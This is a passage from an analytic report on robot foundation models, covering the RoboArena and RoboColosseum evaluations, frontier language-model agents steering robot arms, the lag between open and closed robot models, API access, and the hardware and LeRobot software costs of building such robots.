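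Comparing policies in pairs removes the need for identical test rooms, since two universities cannot reproduce each other's kitchens exactly. A fair comparison only requires both attempts in a pair to start from the same arrangement, so the room, the objects and the task can all change before the next pair. The resulting ranking is only relative, so a policy can win most of its comparisons and still rarely complete a task.

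### RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 612 comparisons run at seven academic institutions. Every site used the same equipment as the DROID dataset, a Franka arm on a movable table with one camera on the wrist and at least one beside the robot. The team tested all seven public policies it knew of that could work on this robot in a new place without further training. All seven were built on PaliGemma, directly or through π0.

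Evaluators gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the policy they preferred and explained why in writing. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores. For example, both policies might complete the task, but only one might do so on the first try.

To check the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task after each pairwise comparison. This gave 612 × 7 = 4,284 attempts, from which the team ranked the policies by average progress. The pairwise ranking agreed more closely with this exhaustive ranking than did one from a conventional laboratory test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 pairwise comparisons were enough to approximate the exhaustive ranking well.

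The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because 1,224 of the 4,284 attempts came from its own pairwise comparisons. Still, the laboratory test used the same policies, so its poorer agreement suggests that a short list of fixed tasks can rank general-purpose policies incorrectly.

The policies worked well with new camera positions, lighting and backgrounds. They were better at picking up, pushing and placing objects than at using tools, handling cloth or following instructions with several steps. The policy that represented movements as bins, as OpenVLA does, did worse than the others on nearly every kind of task and often did not move the robot at all. This supports the suspicion that bins were part of the reason OpenVLA learned poorly from DROID. Karl Pertsch, one of the project's leaders, was also the lead author of the paper on FAST, a competing method, but the evaluators did not know which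 policy was running, so they could not easily have favoured FAST.

The strongest policy, π0-FAST, had trouble following instructions. When an evaluator told it to do nothing, it moved anyway, according to a summary that an OpenAI language model wrote from the evaluators' comments.

RoboArena continues as a public leaderboard. In June 2026, the Chinese start-up Spirit AI took first place ahead of two NVIDIA projects, as The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported. Such leaderboards are rare in robotics, where most benchmarks are not updated after publication, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. But RoboArena's published study covered only one type of robot, and its open-ended design cannot isolate the effect of a single change, such as moving the camera.

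### RoboColosseum's Open Track

RoboColosseum, by Nguyen and colleagues, extended the design to several robots and many more places. In its Open Track, operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Each comparison consisted of two attempts at a new task, for a total of 11,398 attempts. The project's sites include offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators, whereas RoboArena had relied mostly on researchers.

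The five VLAs from the fine-tuning experiment took part, along with three general-purpose AI models that had not been trained as robot policies. The published ratings cover the SO-101, the Franka and the two-armed Bimanual-YAM, but not the humanoid.

The VLAs had not been trained for the tasks, but for each robot the team used versions trained on an existing dataset from that robot, such as DROID for the Franka. The datasets for the SO-101 and the Bimanual-YAM came from MolmoAct2's developers, which may have given MolmoAct2 an advantage on those two robots.

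The software first collected comparisons to produce a rough ranking, then favoured pairs of systems whose relative order was least certain. When the team replayed the data, this method reproduced about 90% of the final ordering of pairs after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000.

### Rating systems that attempt different tasks

A system that happens to get easy tasks will succeed more often than an equally good system that gets hard ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated each system's ability and each task's difficulty together, using a method from educational testing called the Rasch model. If a system has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *β*, the chance of success is:

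p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This is a logistic function. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. Suppose system A has an ability of 0 and system B an ability of 1. The table shows their chances on an easy task and a very hard one. The difficulties are chosen so that A's chances are close to the average success rates in the Open Track.

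| Task | Difficulty | System A (ability 0) | System B (ability 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 31% | 55% |
| Very hard | 5.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The gap in ability is the same on both tasks, but B's lead in success rate shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than one. If A attempted only easy tasks and B only very hard ones, A would have a far higher success rate despite being the weaker system. The model avoids rating A above B in such cases by accounting for task difficulty.

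For the public leaderboard, the team converts ability to a scale like the one used for chess ratings:

R = 1500 + 400θ / ln 10

On this scale, A would have a rating of 1,500 and B a rating of 1,674.

Difficulty is hard to estimate because only two systems attempt each task, so the operator rates every task from 1 to 10. The model learns a typical difficulty for each rating, then adjusts the estimate for each task, lowering it if both systems succeed and raising it if both fail.

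A comparison in which both systems fail gives little information about which is better. If two systems each succeed 10% of the time and their results are independent, both will fail in 81% of comparisons and exactly one will succeed in 18%. Success-based ratings therefore depend heavily on a minority of trials, which is one reason the team also compared systems by how much progress they made.

### How often the robots succeeded

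Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories: moving objects, stacking or arranging them, opening and closing things, turning objects, handling cloth and other soft materials, and using tools or controls. No system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category. MolmoAct2 had the best relative score of the five VLAs in all six, with success rates of 6% to 13%.

The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, but in only 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress in failed attempts fell from 56.6% on the easier tasks to 3.5% on the hardest, where the robots usually failed near the start.

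Part of this drop may come from the rating method. Operators recorded the difficulty rating along with the scores and comments, so someone who had just watched two robots fail may have been more likely to call the task hard. But this effect would have to be very large to explain the whole drop.

An experiment in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why unfamiliar places are difficult. The team fine-tuned π0 on three tasks with a UR5e arm, then ran 2,331 trials while varying the object's position, the table's height and one camera's position. Moving an object about 6 inches, into a part of the table the demonstrations hadn't covered, generally hurt performance the most. Moving the camera about 2.5 feet hurt slightly less, and changing the table height by an inch hurt the least.

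When several things changed at once, their effects roughly added up. In a new building, all of them change, along with the objects and the instruction. Which ones matter most depends on how much the team changed each one, and the experiment tested only one policy, so other models may react differently.

### What the success rates depend on

The 13% figure partly reflects the operators' choice of tasks. They had to choose tasks they thought were feasible, but they could make them as hard as they liked within that limit. Easy tasks, rated 1 to 4, had a success rate of 30.7%, and no category average exceeded 13%, so easy tasks can have made up at most about 42% of the attempts. An easier set of tasks would have produced a higher figure for the same systems.

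The mix of robots and tasks also differed between systems, so one system's success rate may come largely from trials on a cheap single arm and another's from trials on a pair of more precise arms. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the absolute rates reflect these differences. Their relative scores are fairer because the two systems in each comparison use the same robot, objects and instruction.

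The systems also had no training for the tasks. The same five ranked very differently in the Fine-tune Track, where the VLAs were trained for the tasks. The table compares the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The last column shows how closely the Open Track rankings matched when the team split the sites into two random groups and ranked all the systems separately in each.

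| Robot | VLA pairs in the same order in both tracks | Correlation between the tracks | Pairs in the same order in both halves of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 4 of 10 | −0.20 | 59% |
| Franka | 3 of 10 | −0.40 | about 85% |
| Bimanual-YAM | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | about 85% |

Overall, 13 of 30 pairs kept their order after fine-tuning, slightly fewer than the 15 expected by chance. On the Bimanual-YAM, π0.5 rose from fourth place to first, and on the Franka, G0.5 fell from second place to last. The Open Track ranking on these two robots was fairly stable across sites, so random error in that ranking is unlikely to explain all the reversals. On the SO-101, agreement between the two halves was close to the 50% expected by chance, so even the order before fine-tuning is doubtful.

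The tracks also differed in their tasks, the model versions they started from and the scores used for ranking, so the results don't prove that coping with new tasks and learning from demonstrations are unrelated abilities. But the Open Track rankings would have been almost no help in choosing an open model to fine-tune.

### General-purpose models controlling robots

The three systems that were not VLAs were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. They were frontier agents, which are leading general-purpose AI models that steer a robot over the internet through a software interface. Nobody fine-tuned them for the project or gave them any demonstrations.

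At each turn, the agent receives the instruction, the robot's joint positions and a picture from each of the robot's two or three cameras. A fixed text describes the robot, including the order of its joints, how its gripper works and where its cameras are. The text also includes general advice on grasping, such as tilting the gripper for small objects on a table.

The agent must reply with one command that gives a target position for every joint and the gripper, declares the task finished, or gives up. With each movement, it must also write a sentence or two about what it observes and why it chose that motion. The software moves the arm smoothly to the target and sends new pictures. Each trial allows up to 30 replies. The operator decides whether the trial succeeded, even if the agent has declared the task finished.

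Unlike the language models in SayCan and *Code as Policies*, the agent has no learned skills or object detector to call and works out the joint positions itself from the images. The software checks each movement against joint limits and a maximum step size. These checks prevent damage to the robot but do not cover whether the task is a good idea.

Of 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and they were equal in 242. The agents' progress scores were 5.3 percentage points higher on average, but the three models differed considerably.

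| Agent | Average difference in progress from the VLAs it faced | Robots on which it had the highest rating of all systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +12.1 points | SO-101 and Bimanual-YAM |
| GPT-6 Astra | +11.0 points | Franka |
| Grok 4.7 | −7.5 points | None |

Excluding ties, the agents did better in 60% of comparisons, about five standard errors above an even split, so their overall lead is unlikely to be chance. Its size is less certain, partly because the blinding was probably weaker in these comparisons. Agents act much more slowly than VLAs because each decision requires an exchange with a distant server, so an operator could often have guessed which was which. The lead is also in how far the systems got on tasks that both kinds usually failed. No agent or VLA exceeded 13% success in any category.

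The company that made the interface software, Robocurve, offers some supporting evidence. According to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, could perform simple tasks with YAM arms and sometimes outperformed MolmoAct2. The company gave no figures, so the claim adds little to the larger study.

Anthropic's own tests in simulation were less favourable to agents. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a Franka arm in kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. They moved the gripper in small steps and received images and force readings after each one. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, although newer ones got further before failing.

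Using a VLA as a tool raised the models' performance far above this, but the combined system did worse overall than the VLA alone because the models sometimes wrongly overruled it. The strongest models did improve the result on tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

The two studies are compatible if a VLA's advantage comes mostly from familiarity with the task. VLAs usually train on LIBERO's demonstrations before the test, and a general-purpose model without that training is unlikely to match them. In the Open Track, nobody had demonstrations of the tasks, so the VLAs lost most of that advantage. The agents in RoboColosseum were also newer, which may explain some of the difference.

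### Whether conversion is what gives physical reach

These results suggest that a language model can control a robot without first being converted into a robot model. On stationary arms, two of the three agents made more progress on new tasks than the models built specifically for robots. A person with a robot arm and access to one of these agents can skip the conversion, demonstrations and training, though robots are currently unreliable with either approach.

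Conversion still has practical advantages. VLAs act much faster, and in RoboColosseum they could run on a laptop with a powerful graphics card, while each agent depended on its developer's servers. An agent's developer can therefore refuse a request or close an account, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. Fine-tuning on a fixed task also brings reliability that no agent has shown, but the agents did not take part in the Fine-tune Track, so there is no direct comparison on fixed tasks.

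Walking robots still need a separate movement policy. Berman and colleagues found that no language model could get a simulated G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor, even by writing a control program. Balancing it in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made between 0.2 and 0.4. The team paused the simulation between decisions to remove this delay, which is impossible with a physical robot. The delay matters much less for a stationary arm, which can wait for the next command.

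All three agents in RoboColosseum also belong to companies that keep their models' parameters private, so the results do not show that an open-weight language model could do as well through the same interface. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B might not, since it failed at some tasks on the UR3 arm until researchers fine-tuned it. Testing this directly should not require new software, because Robocurve's interface is free to use and, according to the company, works with more than 260 language models.

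## Open and closed robot models from 2023 to 2026

Several leading robotics companies keep the parameters of their robot models private, as the developers of the frontier agents do. How much control this gives them depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same things.

Researchers can measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the months between a closed model and a comparable open one, running both on the same test, or looking for skills that only closed systems have shown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight text models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. Robotics has no equivalent figure because closed robot models have rarely been run on the same tests as open ones.

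### Months between releases

The table gives the main dates up to November 2026. π\*0.6 is a version of Physical Intelligence's model that improved through reinforcement learning on real robots.

| Model | Announced | Open weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (Google) | July 2023 | None, but other researchers released OpenVLA in June 2024 | 11 months |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | 31 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 | 3 months |
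| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 22 April 2025 | September 2025 | 5 months |
| π\*0.6 (Physical Intelligence) | 17 November 2025 | None from the company | Over 11 months so far |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | 16 April 2026 | None | Over 6 months so far |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | August 2026 | About 1 month |
| Praxis-1 (Runway) | September 2026 | 11 November 2026 | About 2 months |

Other researchers took 11 months after RT-2 to build an open model of the same kind, OpenVLA. The gap is eight months if measured from RT-2-X, the closed model from October 2023 that OpenVLA outperformed. Google had published the method, and people who knew it well also moved between employers. Lee reports that five roboticists left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence. At least three OpenVLA researchers, Karl Pertsch, Ashwin Balakrishna and Suraj Nair, later worked on π0.7.

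The other gaps in the table measure how long a company waited before publishing its own model. That wait is a business decision and gives little evidence of how quickly anyone else could have matched the model. When Physical Intelligence (2025) released π0, it called the release an experiment and warned that the model "may or may not work for you". The company had found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks. The weights of π0.5 followed in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openpi*, a copy of the documentation for the company's public repository.

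Physical Intelligence has probably not published the weights of any model later than π0.5. The company's October 2026 announcement links only π0 and π0.5 to its GitHub repository. Enterprise DNA's *OpenPI*, an unreviewed directory listing with GitHub data up to 7 November 2026, names the same two models and shows no change to the repository for 74 days. The Physical Intelligence home page is less reliable on this point, because its list of announcements includes the release of π0's weights but not of π0.5's.

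exla-ai's *OpenPIE-0.6* is a downloadable reimplementation of π0.6, which Physical Intelligence has not released. exla-ai trained it with the reinforcement learning method that Physical Intelligence described, but presumably without the company's private recordings, so the similar name is not evidence of similar ability.

### An open backbone inside a closed model

π0.7 itself starts from an open model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, took Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, and added an action expert with 860 million. Anyone can download the same backbone, so any advantage that π0.7 has must come from what Physical Intelligence did afterwards.

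Much of that work went into the instructions in each training example. Earlier models in the series received a short description of the task. π0.7 also receives the current step, the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label showing whether the robot made a mistake. Some examples include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The scores and labels allow the team to train on clumsy and failed attempts, because the model learns to associate bad movements with low scores. When the robot is in use, the software always sets the score to 5 and the label to "no mistake".

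To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings, with and without the labels. Models with labels kept improving as the team added lower-quality recordings, while models without labels could get worse. In a separate experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the training data hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

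This gives a company with many robots an advantage. Its failures and routine tests become training data, and π0.7 learned partly from recordings of π\*0.6 at work. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, co-founder Sergey Levine says that capabilities now rise "more than linearly with the amount of data". If he is right, private data could widen the gap between open and closed models over time. But the experiments above show only that larger and more varied datasets helped, not how steeply performance rises. Xiaomi has also published a model trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings.

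### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

The best evidence that π0.7 can do something open models can't is that it folded shirts on a pair of UR5e industrial arms with an 80% success rate. Its training data included these arms doing other tasks, but all the laundry recordings came from smaller, lighter robots. π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas people steering a smaller robot usually tilted the gripper.

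Ai and colleagues compared this with ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On average they completed 90.9% of the task, against 85.6% for π0.7. If the model also had 30 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, so the near-tie in success rates is imprecise. The operators were also doing this task for the first time with awkward arms, and the shirts started flat on the table.

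The result also depended on a second network with 14 billion parameters, which generated pictures of the next stage of the fold. Without these pictures, π0.7 did noticeably worse. Generating each set took 1.25 seconds on four H100 data-centre processors, and π0.7 ran on a fifth, so the system would not run on a laptop even if its weights were published.

Open models are known to be weak at moving a skill to another robot. In another team's test on an unfamiliar robot, π0.5 reached for objects but never grasped one. When Ai and colleagues moved two tasks from the UR5e arms to a smaller robot, π0.5 did very poorly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. Part of this ability had therefore appeared by late 2025 in π0.6, which, like π0.7, remains closed.

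### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence's best-known demonstration is putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no recordings. According to its paper *π0.7* (2026), the robot, given only the instruction, made a few false starts and completed part of the task but did not finish. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, repeats a TechCrunch figure of about 5% success at first. This second-hand figure is consistent with the company's description.

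The robot did much better when a person coached it with commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The team then trained a second model on these commands to issue them instead. With that model, the robot did about as well as with live coaching, on this task and four other new ones. Nobody had to steer the arm to record demonstrations, the most laborious part of fine-tuning an open model.

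It is less clear whether the task was new to π0.7. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some from the public DROID dataset, and described them all as quite different from the test. But The Decoder reports in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* that the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. That is close to the sweet potato task, although the robot was different.

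Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large for them to establish which tasks are truly new to the model. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a user who can get a new behaviour by asking for it does not care whether the model has recombined old ones. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it is less helpful for predicting how π0.7 would do on a task that is not closely similar to any in its data. The unfamiliar tasks on which the team reports 60–80% success may include several that are closely similar to tasks in the data.

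The DROID video also weakens the case that the skill depends on private data. Many open models have trained on DROID, so they may have seen the same air fryer. Ai and colleagues found that their own earlier models followed the coaching very poorly, but they did not coach any other developer's model, so their results do not show whether MolmoAct2 or Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would do better than π0.5.

### Closed models on shared tests

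Google's Gemini Robotics line has been the other prominent closed series. Google described it in *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (October 2025). The second paper covers reasoning about physical scenes and transferring motions. Google publishes the Gemma models from which other companies build robot controllers, but restricts access to its own controllers.

The clearest direct comparison of a closed robot model with an open one is still the OpenVLA team's own test against RT-2-X in 2024. The RoboArena study by Atreya and colleagues tested seven policies, all of them public. RoboColosseum did not test Gemini Robotics or π0.7. Its closed systems were general-purpose agents, so their results cannot show how a closed VLA would compare with an open one. Neither study included Generalist, a closed competitor of Physical Intelligence.

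Ai and colleagues compared the closed model π0.7 with π0.5, whose weights are public. π0.7 was clearly better at following instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to both models. The comparison is limited because the same company built both models, chose the tasks and ran the trials. π0.5 was also a year old by then, and Runway's Praxis-1 has since clearly outperformed it in simulation.

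Comparing π0.7's 60–80% with the 13% that no system exceeded in RoboColosseum's blind trials doesn't show how large the gap between open and closed models is, because much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Physical Intelligence had also reported that π0.5 succeeded consistently in unfamiliar homes, yet π0.5 stayed below 13% in the blind trials. The robots, tasks and versions of the model did differ between the two evaluations.

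Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, wrote that the maintainers of the public leaderboard had seen some evidence of manipulation over the preceding weeks and had taken steps to protect the rankings.

### Selling access or publishing weights

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and Generalist each opened a waitlist for an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload recordings, fine-tune the company's latest models on the company's equipment and then control their robots over the internet. Its examples include a wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab. Almond, a robot maker, trained a model to smooth the edges of metal spacers after four days of repeated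 attempts. The announcement gives no success rates.

An API keeps a model's weights private, but relying on one is harder for robots than for text. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* notes that even half a second of delay can be dangerous, and that Sunday Robotics moved its software onto its humanoid because home Wi-Fi was too unreliable. Some of Physical Intelligence's early customers also had network trouble. Both companies ask applicants whether they need to run the model locally. If they agree to this, the weights will be on machines that other companies build, where they are much easier to steal. Others could then get a closed model without its developer choosing to release it.

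Understanding Robots expects leading companies to remain cautious, because broad access also gives competitors information about a model. Google still restricts its robot models a year and a half after introducing them. Physical Intelligence's record fits this expectation, since it published two models within months but has not published its newer ones.

Xiaomi and Runway, by contrast, have released the weights of large models one to two months after announcing them. Neither is primarily a robotics company, and both may gain more from wide adoption than from selling access, although that is a guess about their motives. As long as a few capable companies keep publishing weights, open models can improve beyond π0.5 even if Physical Intelligence stops releasing its own.

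### How long the lag is

Open developers were 8 to 11 months behind Google in 2023 and 2024 on the basic method of turning a vision-language model into a robot controller. This is the best-supported estimate of the lag. For transferring a delicate skill such as folding shirts to a different robot, the public record suggests a lag of at least six months, since π0.7 appeared in April 2026 and none of the open models described here has matched its result. This second estimate assumes that open models lack the ability because nobody has demonstrated it. However, few open developers have tried the task, and they may not have suitable recordings from two such different robots.

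How far open models lag behind closed ones on ordinary tasks is unknown. The lag could be close to zero for a fixed job with 100 demonstrations, where π0.5 succeeds in most trials on some robot arms. It could be more than a year for new tasks in new places. Closed developers may also have stronger unannounced models, which would make all these figures too small. Epoch AI's figure of four months for text models can't be used instead, because a robot model depends far more on recordings that its developer may never share.

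The new APIs could make a better estimate possible. RoboColosseum already controlled robots through remote servers when it tested the frontier agents, so the same software could probably test a closed VLA if the developer accepted the testers as customers and let them publish the results.

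## Robot hardware and software tools as a limit on spread

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copying them costs almost nothing, but every new user still needs a robot, which somebody has to build, ship and maintain. How far open robot models spread therefore depends partly on the price of robots and on the software that connects models to them.

### What robots cost

The SO-101, the small arm used in RoboColosseum, is among the cheapest arms. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, calls it "our flagship robot" in its assembly guide, *SO-101*. The design is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can print the plastic parts, buy the motors and build one. A kit without the printed parts costs $174.99 on Waveshare's *SO-ARM100 / 101 Open-Source 6-Axis Robotic Arm* page. At the arm's launch in 2025, the retailer Seeed Studio charged $220 for a motor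 kit and $35 more for the printed parts, according to *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm*.

Two of these arms on a wheeled cart make a simple mobile robot, and XLeRobot's *Bill of Material* prices the parts at about $660. More capable arms cost much more.

| Robot | Description | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | One small arm | $175 without printed parts | Waveshare, a seller |
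| XLeRobot | Two SO-101 arms on a cart | About $660, without printing, tools, shipping, tax or a laptop | The project's parts list |
| OpenEAI-Arm | One arm with six joints | About $790 to make | The designers |
| Piper or YAM | One light commercial arm | $1,500 to $3,000 | Estimate in *OpenEAI-Platform* |
| ALOHA | Two-armed research set | About €21,000 | Parts list in *LeRobot* |
| Franka, UR5e and similar | One research or industrial arm | $7,000 to over $40,000 | Estimate in *OpenEAI-Platform* |

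The estimates for commercial arms come from researchers presenting a cheaper alternative, so a buyer's actual quotation may differ.

Hardware sellers can also refuse customers, which publishers of downloadable weights cannot do. Waveshare's page has an export notice, worded as NVIDIA's, that bars sales to Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other places and prohibits military use. This barrier is weak for an arm that people can build from a public design and ordinary motors, but stronger for a Franka.

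### The computer that runs the model

The computer a user needs depends more on the model than on the arm. *LeRobot*, the paper on Hugging Face's robotics software, reports how long several policies took to compute one chunk of movements on a 2021 MacBook Pro and on an RTX 4090 graphics card (see table). The smallest, ACT, has no language model and learns a single task.

| Policy | Parameters | Memory on the RTX 4090 | MacBook, main processor | MacBook, graphics processor | RTX 4090 |
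|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 52 million | 0.2 GB | 0.18 s | 0.04 s | 0.005 s |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 1.75 GB | 2.0 s | 0.72 s | 0.10 s |
| π0 | 3.5 billion | 13.3 GB | Over 5 s | Over 5 s | 0.21 s |

The software can compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. If a chunk covers one second of movement, SmolVLA on the laptop's graphics processor is just fast enough, but the robot then acts on images at least 0.7 seconds old. π0 needs a large graphics card. These tests stored every parameter as a 32-bit number, and 16-bit numbers would roughly halve the memory needed.

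LeRobot, like the OpenVLA team's software, can run the policy on a separate computer, so the same graphics card can serve a $200 arm or a Franka. A mobile robot has to carry its computer or rely on a wireless connection.

### LeRobot and its shared recordings

Robot makers use different motors, control software and file formats, and research groups used to write their own code to connect them. LeRobot is a single free library that operates the motors, records demonstrations, trains policies and runs them. During 2025 it went from supporting three robot setups to eight. Its developers say a user can train a policy in under 100 lines of code and run it in under 40.

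The library stores every dataset in the same format, with joint readings, camera video, a written description of the task, the type of robot and the recording rate. Users can combine datasets from different laboratories, or stream them without downloading the whole collection. As with Open X-Embodiment, however, a shared format does not make the movements of different robots comparable.

Even two SO-101 arms differ, because their builders attach the motors at slightly different angles. Each motor reports its position as a whole number *a* from 0 to 4,095, so one step is about 0.09 degrees. When setting up the arm, the user puts it in a standard L-shaped pose, and the software stores each motor's reading in that pose, *a*₀. It then converts every later reading to a shared scale:

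u = (a − a₀) / d

Here *d* is a scale factor that the software calculates from the motor's range of movement. Suppose a shoulder motor reads 2,048 in the standard pose on one arm and 2,150 on another. Without the correction, the second arm's shoulder would be 9 degrees off, which would put the gripper about 6 cm from its target with the arm fully extended. Huang and colleagues used this conversion to take policies trained on one SO-101 and run them on another.

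### What the adoption counts show

By September 2025, more than 2,200 people and groups had shared over 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format. The table gives figures from *LeRobot* for six types of robot. The last column is the average number of recordings per dataset.

| Robot | Downloads | Datasets | Recordings | Recordings per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka (Panda) | 1,878,395 | 588 | 926,776 | 1,576 |
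| xArm | 1,107,329 | 74 | 450,329 | 6,086 |
| WidowX | 832,177 | 100 | 214,117 | 2,141 |
| Kuka | 662,550 | 3 | 419,784 | 139,928 |
| SO-101 | 319,586 | 3,965 | 58,299 | 15 |
| SO-100 (the SO-101's predecessor) | 278,697 | 5,161 | 78,510 | 15 |

The two cheap arms account for 92% of these datasets but only 6% of the recordings. Their datasets average 15 recordings, while teams that fine-tune a model usually record 50 to 100 for a task. Many of the shared datasets are therefore probably first attempts or tests, although some users may split one task across several datasets, and others never publish their data. The count is good evidence that thousands of people have connected an arm and recorded something, but much weaker evidence that they got a robot working.

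Download counts are an even weaker measure of how many robots are in use. The most downloaded recordings come from the Franka, an expensive arm, and many of the people downloading them probably want training data and don't own one. One person can also download the same dataset many times.

The counts also do not mainly measure the use of converted language models. ACT dominated the policies that LeRobot users uploaded, and was consistently among those they trained and ran most often. The developers attribute this to its speed and its ability to learn a task from about 50 demonstrations. So in 2025, many owners of cheap arms were training a small network for one task instead of adapting a VLA.

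Sales figures are scarce. In September 2025, XLeRobot relayed a claim that its partner WowRobo had sold more than 5,000 SO-101 arms worldwide. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim, which is more than a year old. Recording demonstrations usually takes two arms, so those sales could represent as few as 2,500 users. The total number of SO-101 arms is higher, because other companies sell them and some people print their own.

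### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal still needed regulatory approval, according to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. These totals cover every kind of AI and don't show how many people use robots.

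NVIDIA already makes the GR00T robot models, the RoboLab benchmark and the processors that most robot developers use for training. If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, it will also own LeRobot and the site where its competitors publish their weights. The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* describes Hugging Face's robotics work as a "budding" business that could help NVIDIA's plans for physical AI.

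Jensen Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that users will not need NVIDIA hardware, but his announcement doesn't mention robots. Lilly reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. If NVIDIA restricted the site, people would keep the models and code they had already downloaded, but rebuilding a shared collection of that size elsewhere would be harder.

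### A newcomer's budget for one task

Someone with a laptop but no robot might want an SO-101 to do one simple job, such as putting a cup on a shelf. The table shows the cost of the cheapest setup and of one that copies the camera, lighting and objects from the rig that Huang and colleagues built. It counts both arms at the $200 in their parts list and, as before, assumes that an A100 processor rents for $2 an hour.

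| Item | Cheapest version | Copy of the test rig |
|---|---|---|
| Two SO-101 arms | $400 | $400 |
| Cameras | $28 for two webcams | $439 for a depth camera and a webcam |
| Light box and objects | Already owned | $369 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 to 15 hours | $20 to $30 | $20 to $30 |
| Running the model for half an hour of tests | $1 | $1 |
| Total | About $450 | About $1,230 |

Shipping, tax and access to a 3D printer would add to both costs. Buying the arms assembled costs more. The Australian reseller Pakronics sells the *SO-ARM101 Low-Cost AI Arm Servo Motor Kit Pro for LeRobot (Assembled Version)* for A$714.19.

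The work would take about five hours of the person's time. XLeRobot estimates an hour and a half to assemble two arms, and the newcomer who copied Huang and colleagues' rig needed up to an hour. Recording 100 demonstrations would take about two hours and testing less than half an hour. The total leaves out printing the parts and fixing mistakes, which could easily take longer than the rest.

A newcomer would probably get a useful but unreliable result. After fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 77.6% of trials on the SO-101 in RoboColosseum and 54% in Huang and colleagues' tests, and both teams had more experience than a newcomer.

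Using a Franka arm would not change the training bill, but the arm alone would cost at least $7,000 and possibly several times that. The price of the robot limits what most individuals can attempt far more than the cost of computing does.

### How far cheap arms go

One view is that cheap arms and open tools have already removed the barrier. When the SO-101 launched, Hugging Face claimed that a user could train it in minutes from any consumer desktop or laptop. That is optimistic for a VLA, because fine-tuning one usually takes hours of data-centre computing. But other evidence supports the view. A newcomer set up the test rig from written instructions, one of the benchmark's four developers was at a high school, and the entire budget is less than the price of many laptops.

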